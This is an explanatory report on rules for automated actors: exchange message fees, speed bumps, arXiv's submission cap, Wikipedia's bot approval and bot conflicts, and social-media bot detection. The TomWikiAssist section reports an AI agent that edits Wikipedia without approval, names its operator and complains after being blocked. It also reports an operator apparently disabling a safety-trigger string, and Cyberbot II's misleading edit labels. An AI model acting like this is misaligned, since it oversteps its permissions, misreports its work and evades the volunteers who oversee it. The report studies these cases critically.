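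In June 2012 the American exchange Direct Edge began to penalise firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month. It dropped the scheme three months later. It told the US regulator that the penalty might have discouraged useful orders, such as offers at several different prices in shares that rarely trade. This is the exchange's own account and there was no control group, but it is consistent with the loss of depth in Milan.

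### Milder results in Norway, better ones in India

Oslo's exchange aimed its fee at traders who send orders and cancel them almost immediately, and designed it to spare market makers. When a share's price moves, a market maker shifts both of its offers in the same direction. One of the two shifts gives other traders a better price than before, so it doesn't count towards the limit. In quiet periods most of a market maker's offers last more than a second, so they don't count either.

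Nearly all of the fall in the order-to-trade ratio came before traders had any reason to react to the fee. Jørgensen and colleagues report that the average ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 16.7 in autumn 2012, just after the fee began, while spreads narrowed. That comparison makes the fee look successful, but the ratio had already fallen to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, and the exchange announced the fee only on 25 May.

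Jørgensen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two groups of shares in May and September. One group had high ratios earlier in the year, so the fee was more likely to affect it. Its ratio fell by about 11 relative to the other group, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude chance. Spreads and depth worsened very slightly, again by amounts that could easily be chance. So the Oslo data provide no clear evidence that the fee damaged trading, and only weak evidence that it reduced the number of orders.

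Jørgensen and colleagues also looked at individual traders. In 64 cases a trader had sent more than 50 orders per trade in a particular share in May, and by September the ratio in those cases had fallen by 36% on average. In the other 2,311 cases it had risen by 54%. They take this as evidence that heavy users responded to the fee. Some probably did, but a trader selected for an extreme month is likely to have a more ordinary one later even if nothing changes, and the same effect in reverse would be expected to raise the ratio in the other cases.

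The exchange told the researchers that no trader had yet paid the fee. Traders may have adjusted their programs in time, or hardly any may have been over the limit to begin with. Jørgensen and colleagues found one ratio of 944:1 in May, but they counted every order, including those the exchange would have exempted, so their figures don't show how many traders would have had to pay.

India's first fee came about because the National Stock Exchange noticed in 2009 that some firms were sending very large numbers of futures and options orders that rarely led to trades, and that these orders were slowing the system for everyone else. An earlier draft of the main Indian study, *When do regulatory hurdles work?* (2017), explains that many were "immediate or cancel" orders, which the exchange cancels if it can't execute them at once. Traders were using them to look for price differences between markets.

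Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2022), in *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, compared trading for three months before and after the fee. Their control group was 39 companies without futures, matched by size, price and trading activity to 39 companies with futures. The shares of the companies with futures were exempt from the fee, but they would have made a poor control group because traders could switch to them.

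The fee reduced the average number of messages per trade in the futures from about 26 by about 4, or 16%. Half the spread fell by about 0.06 percentage points from an average of 0.19% of the price, and the quantity on offer rose by roughly 15%. Prices absorbed new information slightly more slowly over periods of a few seconds, but this effect disappeared over longer periods. As the researchers had expected, some traders moved to the shares, where the order-to-trade ratio rose by about a quarter from a very low level. That didn't make the shares more expensive to trade.

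The data also record what kind of trader sent each order. The ratio fell most clearly among traders who were neither institutions nor firms trading on their own account, a group that includes retail traders and informal fund managers. Firms trading on their own account, many of which Aggarwal and colleagues believe were acting as market makers, did not significantly reduce their ratios. They left their orders in the market for longer and lost less money to traders who took outdated offers.

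The exchange noticed the fall in ratios too. In June 2010 it lowered the fee and raised the thresholds.

By 2012 algorithms accounted for a much larger share of Indian trading, and the regulator, SEBI, ordered exchanges to introduce a new fee that applied only to algorithmic orders more than 1% away from the last traded price. Traders responded by moving their orders closer to that price. The share of futures orders more than 1% away fell by about 13 percentage points, but Aggarwal and colleagues found no significant change in the overall order-to-trade ratio and little change in liquidity.

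That result doesn't rule out that the fee reduced traders' orders. The ratio averaged about 69 before the fee but varied widely, and the margin of error around the estimated effect runs from a fall of about 15 to a rise of about 31. A fall of 15 would be 22%, proportionally more than the first fee's effect. More than half of the 41 companies in the sample were also about to lose their futures contracts because SEBI had changed the eligibility rules. The study does show that traders dodged the fee.

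### Whose orders disappeared

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that Oslo avoided the problems of Canada and Italy because of its exemptions. Aggarwal and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from India, where a fee that covered every order worked and traders got around one that didn't. Neither explanation fits the other countries very well. If exemptions protect liquidity, India's first fee, which had no exemptions and was similar in structure to Italy's, should have reduced it. Trading should also have improved in Canada and Italy if a fee works when it covers every order.

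In their 2017 draft, Aggarwal and colleagues gave more credit to clear objectives. India's exchange wanted to relieve an overloaded system, while SEBI was responding to general unease about algorithms. This explanation seems right for India, and Consob's aims were also rather broad. But spreads also widened under IIROC, which had the clear objective of making the firms that generated messages pay for the computers that monitored them.

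A better explanation may be which traders cut their orders. In Canada market makers cut back, and in Italy the loss of depth suggests that they did too. In India in 2009 the cuts came mostly from other traders, whose failed orders had interfered with everyone else's trading, and market makers could then operate at less risk. This would explain why a similar rule had opposite effects in Milan and Mumbai. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and no study tested it across the four countries.

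Oslo's fee and India's second fee were more alike than their reputations suggest. Both exempted many orders, and neither had a clear effect on the overall ratio or on most measures of liquidity. Jørgensen and colleagues consider Oslo's fee a success because it did no harm, while Aggarwal and colleagues consider India's a disappointment because it brought no improvement.

A trader in Oslo could avoid the fee by leaving an order in place for more than a second, which gives other people a real chance to accept it. But a trader in India could avoid it by moving an order to within 1% of the last price and then cancelling it as quickly as before. An exemption is safer if the easiest way to qualify for it is to do something useful. This probably applies even more to AI agents, which can look for the easiest way themselves without waiting for a programmer.

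Any explanation has to be tentative, because there are only five rule changes to compare. The countries differed in how much of their trading was automated, whether traders had another exchange to go to, and how much firms feared the regulator. India's exchange was also congested in 2009. An exchange with plenty of spare capacity would gain less from the same fee, even if the fee fell on exactly the right traders.

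### A delay instead of a fee

Some exchanges have tried to slow traders down with a brief delay on incoming orders, called a speed bump, instead of a fee. The American exchange IEX, for example, delays orders by 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the advantage of having the fastest connection.

Alpha, a smaller Canadian exchange, introduced a speed bump in 2015. It delayed orders that accepted existing offers by one to three milliseconds, but certain orders that posted new offers could skip the delay. This gave market makers some protection against sniping.

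The same head start can also hurt ordinary investors. Suppose a fund splits an order to buy 10,000 shares among several exchanges, including Alpha. The other exchanges execute their parts first, and a market maker on Alpha sees those trades and withdraws its offer while Alpha's part of the order is still waiting. The fund then has to buy the remaining shares elsewhere at a higher price.

Researchers disagree about which effect was stronger. Aggarwal and colleagues cite two studies of the change. One found that trading got worse both on Alpha and on exchanges without a speed bump. The other found that liquidity improved slightly, but that Alpha lost a significant share of its business. Alpha changed its trading fees when it introduced the speed bump, so it's hard to know how much of either result the speed bump caused. If the first study is right, the other exchanges are also a poor control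 group.

### When attempts are almost free

Public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, show what happens when sending a message becomes cheaper instead. Flashbots, a company that studies trading on these networks, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that trading bots had taken up much of the new capacity on networks that had expanded. The bots look for small price differences between markets. Many keep submitting transactions without first checking for an opportunity, and each transaction does nothing unless it finds one.

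Bots can profit even when most of their attempts fail. If a successful trade earns $5 and each attempt costs one cent, a bot breaks even when one attempt in 500 succeeds. If extra capacity lowers the cost to a tenth of a cent, it breaks even at one in 5,000. The network's operators intended the extra capacity for people who wanted cheaper payments, but bots can fill it with failed attempts until fees rise again. India's exchange faced a similar problem in 2009 with orders that almost never led to trades. Adding capacity may not relieve congestion for long unless something else makes failed attempts expensive.

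### A cap on papers

On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

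This doesn't show that the cap failed. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month, so on that trend alone arXiv would have received about 41,500 papers in October. The actual figure was only about 600 higher. Monthly totals also vary with conference deadlines and university terms, and a surge of new AI-assisted papers could have hidden a real reduction. These figures don't include a comparable server without a cap as a control. A few more months of data would help, as would a comparison with the same months in earlier years.

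A cap on each person also doesn't necessarily hold down the total. It doesn't affect people who were already submitting one or two papers a month, and it doesn't limit the number of newcomers. If 1,000 people had each been submitting five papers a month, the cap would stop at most 3,000 papers, and 3,000 new submitters with one paper each would cancel that out. Prolific authors can also divide submissions among their team. A team of five can still post ten papers a month, without using false identities, if each member submits two.

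The cap could still be useful if a few people were taking up much of the moderators' time, but the total doesn't show whether they were. A better test would be to count the papers submitted before and after October from teams that used to exceed the limit, and to check whether their coauthors had begun submitting in their place.

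## Wikipedia's record of approving and watching its bots

Wikipedia's volunteers examine each bot's task before the bot starts, whereas an exchange that charges for messages doesn't need to know what any order is for. The English edition has had a committee for this, the Bot Approvals Group, in some form since 2004. Page histories, approval requests and arguments are public, so researchers can compare what operators promised with what their bots did.

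### How a bot gets permission

Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, anyone who wants to run a bot files a public request describing exactly what it will do. The applicant should be an editor in good standing who already knows the kind of work involved. Anyone can comment, and the applicant has to show that other editors want the task done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group then usually allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the edits and repairs any mistakes. Approval covers only that task, so a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs new approval to remove deleted files.

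Each bot has its own account, whose page must name the operator's account. The operator's account can be pseudonymous, but it has a history the operator presumably doesn't want to lose, much like the established names in Friedman and Resnick's model. The operator must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions promptly and politely, but shouldn't answer from the bot's account. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or does more than it was approved to do. The group can also withdraw its approval, but it has no authority over operators. Disputes about their conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary procedures.

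The 2024 policy sets a norm of at most 20 edits a minute unless the group explicitly approves more, which is looser than the ten-second spacing that Tsvetkova and colleagues described. Neither limit does much to hold down the total, since even one edit every ten seconds allows 8,640 a day. The main purpose is to let other people review the edits while the bot is running. Operators can also program a bot to slow down whenever Wikipedia's databases fall behind. This resembles the fee that rises with the load, except that the operator loses time rather than money.

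The policy is much stricter about edits that require judgement. Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar, because nobody can foresee every case in which an apparent mistake is intentional. Exceptions require either proof that no errors will arise or agreement among editors to accept some. This restriction would cover most of what an AI agent might do for an encyclopedia.

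Approval doesn't guarantee that people will like a bot. reframe[Tech] describes HagermanBot, an early bot that added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. The group had approved it and it worked as intended, but some editors resented having a program tell them how to sign their comments.

### Whether the bots fight

In the best-known study of Wikipedia's bots, Tsvetkova and colleagues used reverts as a measure of disagreement. Over ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times each. Bots averaged 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. The researchers warned that these averages don't mean bots are more prone to reverting, because bots edit far more than people do. Reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. But the researchers concluded that well-meant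 bots could end up in "continuous disagreement", and they blamed the lack of a formal way for operators to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, went back to the public records to see what the bots had been doing. One supposed fight that Tsvetkova's coauthors had mentioned to journalists concerned the title of an article on relations between Japan and the United States. In 2009, a person renamed the article to add spaces around a dash. An older title then forwarded readers to the previous title, which forwarded them to the new one. A bot called Xqbot changed the older title to forward directly to the new one. Seven months later, another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot repaired the links in the same way.

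DarknessBot's repair restored an earlier version of the forwarding page exactly, so it counts as a revert of Xqbot under the standard definition. But the only disagreement was between people, about a dash, and both bots were running the same code for the same purpose.

Geiger and Halfaker found 244,793 reverts of one bot by another in English Wikipedia's articles from 2001 to 2016. In 93.2% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other on that page. Only 1.46% belonged to exchanges in which the two bots reverted each other more than twice. The median time between an edit and its revert was 138 days. Across all seven language editions in the study, 95.8% of reverts between bots came from repairing forwarding pages or maintaining links between articles on the same subject in different languages.

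Approved maintenance can look like conflict when bots' reversals are only counted. In March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days, which by count alone looks like the largest bot fight on record. It was removing links between languages from individual articles, where they had become redundant after Wikipedia moved them into Wikidata, a shared database. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, applied to do this as his 32nd proposed task for the bot, and the group approved it within two days. He also obtained approval from other language editions and set up a public page to track the work. Addbot averaged one removal every 12 seconds and finished with no major objections.

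The total is a little puzzling, because Geiger and Halfaker counted only 99,694 bot-on-bot reverts in English articles for the whole of 2013. The larger figure presumably covers other kinds of page or uses a looser definition. Either way, the Wikidata clean-up matters for the wider dispute, because it happened after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied and probably added many unanswered reverts to the later data. But it can't explain most of the difference between the studies. Even if every bot-on-bot revert in 2013 went unanswered, about 89% of those in the other years would still have had no reply.

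The two studies also seem to contradict each other about retaliation, since Tsvetkova and colleagues found that bots reverted each other in return more often than people did. The results probably differ because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker counted replies on a single page. If Xqbot fixes an edit by DarknessBot on one page and DarknessBot fixes an edit by Xqbot on another, Tsvetkova's method counts an exchange, while Geiger and Halfaker's counts two unrelated repairs. For two bots that do the same maintenance, Geiger and Halfaker's method seems more accurate.

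Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict accounted for about 0.5% of bot-on-bot reverts in articles, and at most 4%. They sorted reverts by the explanations that bots attach to their edits, then checked random samples by hand. Both are English speakers and identified almost no fights outside the English edition, so they may have missed some in other editions. Both had also volunteered on Wikipedia for over a decade and worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, where Halfaker was still employed. This experience equipped them to interpret the records, but it may also have made them somewhat sympathetic to the system. They published their data and code, so others can check the classification.

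### The fights that were real

Some bots really did work against each other, and Geiger and Halfaker traced how those cases ended.

| Bots | Cause | Extent | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RussBot and Cydebot, 2009 | An administrator renamed a category but left an old instruction in place for RussBot | A short exchange | RussBot's operator noticed and removed the instruction |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot, 2010–2012 | Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening | 41 reverts over two and a half years | An operator changed the code after somebody pointed out the problem |
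| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Mathbot's lists linked to pages that guidelines said not to link to directly | Two months and 17,500 words of debate | Editors agreed to keep the disputed links in a separate set of lists |
| Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT, 2016 | A bug made Cyberbot II delete references that it was supposed to repair | 396 reverts on 15 pages | The operator switched the bot off, fixed it and explained the error |

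The operators wanted different things only in the argument over Mathbot's lists. The other conflicts were mistakes, and were fixed by telling an operator who was willing to listen. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem.

Part of the first study's conclusion holds up. Harmless bots can undo each other's work for years without anyone noticing, as Mathbot and FrescoBot did, and approving each bot separately doesn't prevent it. The claim that such fights were common doesn't hold up. The study also claimed that operators had no formal way to coordinate, but they had one by at least 2013, when Shoreland used it. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the conflict they had measured ended that year, when the links between languages moved to Wikidata.

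The bug in Cyberbot II also shows that a bot's edit labels can be wrong. While the bot was deleting references, it kept labelling each edit as a rescue of a source, because its operator had written the label in advance. Anyone who monitored the bot by its labels would have thought it was working correctly. AI agents that write their own activity reports could create the same problem, so a supervisor would have to compare the reports with the edits.

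Malfunctions seem to be a bigger problem than conflicts between bots. Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* examined four busy bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found no such conflicts. But on 7 January one of the bots, RonBot, began adding footballers to a list of players with no stated position, although most of their articles did state one. 87% of its edits that day were soon undone. Editors reported the fault and asked for a block, and the operator seems to have started repairs two or three days later. Cyberbot I twice erased the entire page where editors requested new usernames, and each time a person restored it about two hours later. The paper was a small student project that examined only some of the edits by hand, but its findings fit those of the larger study.

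### When the vandalism bot was away

ClueBot NG reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia, and in the first half of 2011 it stopped working four times, for days or weeks each. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used the outages to measure what the bot contributed. While it was down, the time before someone reverted an edit almost doubled. Editors and other programs also reverted a smaller share of the vandalism at first, but they eventually reverted the rest.

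This is stronger evidence than most of the studies of message fees offer. The outages were probably unrelated to the amount of vandalism, and the bot stopped and restarted four times, so some other change is less likely to explain the result. The result suggests that the bot mainly sped up cleanup. Without it, people and other programs still repaired the damage, but readers had longer to come across it.

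Wikipedia also depends on the volunteers who run its bots. Editors keep a list of core bots partly because they worry about what would happen if an operator became unavailable. RonBot shut down permanently after its operator died. Making one person responsible for each bot makes complaints easy to resolve, but if that person is absent, the bot can stop or have nobody to repair it. The bot policy partly addresses this problem by letting approval lapse once both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

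Fast clean-up can harm newcomers. Geiger and Halfaker's 2017 paper refers to earlier research in which bots that fight spam and vandalism reverted people's first contributions, and to newcomers who couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or a program. The policy lets a vandalism bot run unsupervised if editors have accepted its rate of false alarms. If newcomers made 20,000 good edits a day, a bot that wrongly reverted only one in 1,000 would still remove 20 of them a day, each within moments. An experienced editor knows how to restore an edit and whom to ask about it, but a newcomer may leave.

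Studies of reverts can easily miss newcomers who leave after being reverted. Tsvetkova and colleagues classified anyone whose every edit had been reverted as a vandal and excluded those accounts, acknowledging that some belonged to discouraged newcomers who had given up. This was reasonable for a study of long-running disputes, but it removed the people most harmed by a bot that reverts too readily. Activity records also can't show whether someone left because of a revert.

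### Editions with few people to check

Tsvetkova and colleagues cite earlier research in which bots made more than half of all edits in Wikipedia's editions in small and endangered languages, and in some cases nearly all of them. Most of that work was adding links between articles and languages, so a high share of bot edits didn't necessarily mean that bots had written the text.

A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the roughly six million articles in the Wikipedia edition for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish contributor, built it to turn database entries about species and places into short articles. The edition became one of the largest Wikipedias by number of articles, with only a small group of regular editors to maintain them. The articles follow templates, so they are fairly predictable, but an error in a database can spread to thousands of pages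 before anybody reads one.

Greenlandic Wikipedia's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, asked for its closure because hardly any Greenlandic speakers were contributing and people who didn't know the language were adding faulty machine translations. Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close it in 2025. An approval system for bots would have done little to help, because a person can paste in a machine translation from an ordinary account.

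Both editions lacked enough readers with the knowledge and time to check the text. Oversight was also uneven among the larger editions. In 2017, according to Geiger and Halfaker, the English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators, the German about 200 and the Chinese about 75. Editions too small to run their own approval process can rely on a stricter global one, which Addbot went through. The global process can establish whether a bot's code works, but it can't provide people who speak the edition's language.

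English Wikipedia requires approval before anyone uses automated tools to create pages on a large scale. Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", though nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages. Since 2022, most mass-created articles have also needed at least one independent source with substantial coverage of the subject. These rules limit how much text can be added before somebody has looked at a sample, which seems more useful than limiting edits per minute.

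### An agent that hadn't applied

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several others. The most detailed report, The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, describes the account as an AI agent built with Anthropic's language model Claude and with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. Volunteers who review new articles recognised the prose as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent and publicly took responsibility for the accuracy of its work. An editor soon blocked it as an unapproved bot.

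The Wikipedian reports that the agent worked at a human pace, but TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, a blog post of 12 March, described the editing as "at scale". Neither source gives the number of edits, but the reviewers noticed the agent's writing rather than its speed. A limit of 20 edits a minute wouldn't have stopped an agent producing a handful of articles.

A few days after the block, the blocking editor asked what the account was for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent could reply because blocked accounts can usually still post on their own discussion page. It said that its operator had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles itself, and that he hadn't reviewed the edits before publication. It also named the operator. This was awkward for the editors, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and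 they couldn't tell whether the name was right or the model had made it up.

The agent then posted a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns", citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and that people were asking who ran it. Administrators responded by removing its access to the discussion page. The agent posted about the episode on its blog and on Moltbook, the network for AI agents.

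The agent may not have complained on its own initiative. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software company, confirmed to 404 Media that he ran the agent. He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. He had thought it could fill important gaps in the encyclopedia and considered the ban an overreaction. A language model's explanation of how it chose its articles is weak evidence in any case, because it can sound plausible whether or not it is true.

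The editors also tried posting a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude and stop it from responding. Accounts differ on whether it worked. According to The Wikipedian, the agent stopped responding after the first attempt but not after the second, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the code in between. Gizmodo and the agent's own post describe the string as ineffective. The block came at about the same time as the first attempt, so the string may not have caused the agent to stop. If The Wikipedian is right, an operator can disable this kind of safeguard within days. The string also would not have worked on an agent built with another company's model.

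The approval rule made the block simple because running an automated account without permission was enough to justify it. The editors didn't have to prove that the articles were bad or decide how much of the work was the operator's. Even the agent called the block fair in its post. The rule was much less useful for finding the agent. That depended on volunteers who could recognise AI prose.

If Jacobs had applied, he would probably have failed. "Add important things that are missing" isn't a precise task, and choosing subjects and summarising sources takes the kind of judgement that the policy doesn't let unsupervised bots exercise. Applying would still have given editors an accountable person to question, under a username if he preferred. Instead, they spent days questioning the agent and searching for its operator. According to the agent, he learned about the edits only when the editors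 did.

Almost immediately afterwards, on 19 March, editors reported that another account, HermeneuticMind, was adding AI-generated text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It was using residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account stopped editing and an administrator blocked it, but The Wikipedian mentions no operator who could be held responsible. Somebody with access to such proxies can easily return under another name. Both accounts were caught, so the two cases are little evidence of how many agents edit unnoticed.

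### The rule of 20 March 2026

English Wikipedia's editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, before TomWikiAssist appeared. Some argued that the existing rules already covered agents, because the policy treats fast, careless editing the same whether a person or a program does it. Others replied that an agent can also do damage slowly. People using chatbots were a problem too, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors.

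The earlier guideline prohibited only using language models to create new articles from scratch. On 20 March, editors adopted a broader one that prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content". The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. The new guideline makes exceptions for translation and for suggesting small improvements to an editor's own writing, provided that a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair (2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*) that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and so cause more disruption than a person using the same model.

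The rule's wording seems to have changed slightly within a week. Adair's article of 23 March quotes permission to suggest "refinements", while Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), published four days later, quotes the narrower "basic copyedits". The rule applies only to the English edition. The Wikimedia Foundation told Gizmodo that volunteers set such policies and that other language editions were still discussing theirs.

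The new rule covers where text comes from, whereas the bot policy covers who may automate what. An agent that only repaired links could presumably still apply for approval as a bot, while a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph now breaks the rules without automating anything. The new rule is also harder to enforce. Editors can sometimes spot an unapproved bot by its speed or regularity, but a well-edited AI paragraph may look like anyone else's, and Information Age noted that the guideline didn't explain how editors would enforce it. The work falls to the volunteers who were already struggling with the reports, and an AI agent can write an article much faster than they can check one.

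## Estimates of hidden bots on social media

Wikipedia's editors can look up what an approved bot has done and who runs it. On social networks, many bots pose as people, so those who govern these networks first have to work out how many there are. Published estimates for Twitter, now called X, range from 9% to 68% of accounts.

### How researchers look for them

The simplest method is to have people read an account's profile and recent posts and judge whether a program runs it. This is slow, and it works less well now that language models can write the posts. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on bots, cites a study of about 1,000 participants, most of whom couldn't tell a bot's posts from a person's.

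A trained classifier extends people's judgements about which accounts are bots to accounts that nobody has read. Botometer, built at Indiana University, was widely used. According to *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025), it took an account's profile and latest 200 tweets, calculated over 1,000 features such as timing, language and sentiment, and compared them with accounts that people had already labelled to score how likely the account was to be a bot. Researchers then had to choose the score above which they would count an account as a bot. That paper used 0.5 because the scores in its data fell into two groups on either side, but a different cut-off would have given a different number of bots. Labelling mistakes also carry over into a classifier's results, and it may miss any kind of bot that its training examples didn't include.

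An account with a high bot score may be open about being automated. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) used old Botometer scores for about 28,900 accounts that had tweeted about COVID-19. Many of the high-scoring accounts were open bots that shared papers and science news. Among the top 1% of scores, 17.8% of accounts had a word such as "bot" or "preprint" in their names, compared with under 1% of accounts at the bottom. Botometer stopped operating on 31 May 2023, after Twitter changed its terms for outside access to its data, so its scores can't reflect X today.

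Another method looks for groups of accounts that behave too much alike, rather than judging each account separately. Suppose two accounts each share 20 of the day's 1,000 most popular links. If they chose independently, they would have less than one link in common on average, so an overlap of 15 would be very suspicious. But supporters of the same party don't choose independently either. *Information Pathways* found no significant difference in bot scores between coordinated accounts and others, which suggests that much of the coordination was between people.

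Platforms can see things that outsiders can't, such as which accounts share a device or an internet address, so their own bot counts should be the best available. But platforms have a reason to keep those counts low. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

### Why the published shares differ

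The most familiar estimate, that 9–15% of Twitter users are bots, is out of date. Tsvetkova and colleagues repeated it in their 2024 review, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) also gave it, along with an equivalent of 48 million accounts. That number is 15% of 320 million, roughly Twitter's monthly user count in early 2017. The California committee's analysis cites a later estimate of 25–68% for 2022, a range too wide to show whether bots were a minority or a majority.

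Meta estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake in the last quarter of 2024. This figure is hard to compare with the others because it includes fake accounts that people run by hand and excludes those Meta had already removed. Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the same quarter, so a low share can coexist with a very large number of attempts. If the 3% applies to Facebook's roughly three billion monthly users, there were about 90 million fake accounts at any one time, and Meta removed about 15 times that number during the quarter. The average fake account would then have lasted about six days, though many probably lasted minutes and some years.

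As on Wikipedia, the answer depends on whether one counts accounts or actions. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) reports on a labelled dataset in which bots were a minority of the accounts (43%) but wrote most of the posts (52%). These percentages don't apply to the whole platform, because the share of bots in a labelled dataset depends on which accounts its compilers included.

Measuring the attention bots receive gives yet another estimate. In one set of Twitter interactions that Tsvetkova and colleagues describe, bots started 21% of the replies, mentions and other contacts between accounts but received only 5%. People mostly dealt with other people, though the bots' reposts could still have influenced their feeds.

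The newest figures for X count only the accounts it has caught. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) covers a purge in July 2026, and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* covers a network of about 200,000 accounts that the company reported in August. Even 200,000 accounts would be at most about 0.1% of a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Only about 200 of the accounts in the bot farm were posting the material against AI data centres that made the news. Neither count includes the bots X missed, and nobody outside the company seems to have a reliable figure for 2026.

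### What a 95% detector gets wrong

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people. The table shows the results when a platform runs it on 10,000 accounts.

| | 5% of accounts are bots | 60% of accounts are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 475 | 5,700 |
| People flagged | 475 | 200 |
| Bots passed | 25 | 300 |
| People passed | 9,025 | 3,800 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are bots | 50% | 97% |
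| Share of passed accounts that are bots | 0.3% | 7% |

When bots are rare, half of the flagged accounts belong to people, because people far outnumber bots. When bots are the majority, 97% of flags are correct, but a pass is less reliable, since about one in 14 accounts that pass is a bot. In both cases, each person has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. Moderators who see that nearly all flags are correct may be tempted to stop reading appeals, which would leave wrongly flagged people with no recourse.

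The same errors distort estimates. In the first case the detector flags 950 accounts, or 9.5%, which is nearly twice the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the rates above, this gives (9.5 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 5%. But if the false alarm rate were 8%, the same 9.5% flag rate would imply that only 1.7% of accounts were bots. Correcting this three-point error cuts the estimate by two-thirds, and such errors are easy to make when people disagree about the labels.

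Where bots are the majority, the greater danger is overestimating how many of them the detector catches. Suppose 60% of accounts are bots, but the detector catches only half of them because many run on new language models. It flags 32% of all accounts. A researcher who still assumes the 95% detection rate would calculate that 30% of accounts are bots, half the true figure. In this case, 44% of the accounts that passed would be bots.

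Users' suspicions don't correct these errors very well. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) compared the accounts people had submitted to Botometer with 3.2 billion tweets from the same period. The public mostly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English. These accounts later went silent more often than comparable accounts. This may be because the public was good at spotting bots, or because people reported or harassed the accounts they suspected until those accounts stopped posting.

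### What platforms count as automation

Makhortykh and colleagues found that few of the nine platforms they examined in 2020 and 2021 formally defined a bot. Twitter defined one as "an automated account – nothing more or less", but in practice it relied on how often an account posted, so it sometimes classified people as bots. A rule based on posting frequency flags a football fan who comments on every minute of a match but misses a bot that posts three times a day. In the labelled dataset that *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* describes, bots averaged 305 tweets and people 231, a gap too small for any threshold to separate them cleanly.

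Other platforms formally allowed bots. Discord had a separate account type for automation, with its own rate limits, and Viber required bots to register. Telegram let a bot open an account without a phone number but required one from its developer, so the identity check applied to the operator. Twitter asked developers to disclose that their accounts were automated but hadn't given them a clear way to do it. These rules help with operators who are willing to declare their bots, and they simplify enforcement, as prior approval did in the TomWikiAssist case.

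In its July 2026 purge, X seems to have defined bots by their conduct. The company was targeting automated replies and fake engagement, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the site's value lay in "an authentic pulse on humanity". A definition based on conduct fits AI accounts better than a frequency rule does, since the objection is to a program starting conversations as though it were a person. It is also harder to apply, because the platform has to decide whether a program wrote a reply and whether it matters that a person approved the reply before posting it.

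Detection may miss bots under any of these definitions. The California committee's analysis cites another study in which researchers easily created AI-run accounts that major platforms neither detected nor removed.

### Coordinated AI accounts

Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 of swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. These agents adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. Older botnets repeated a message on a schedule. In a swarm, one account could complain about a new tax as a shopkeeper, and a week later another could raise the same complaint as a student, in different words and to different people.

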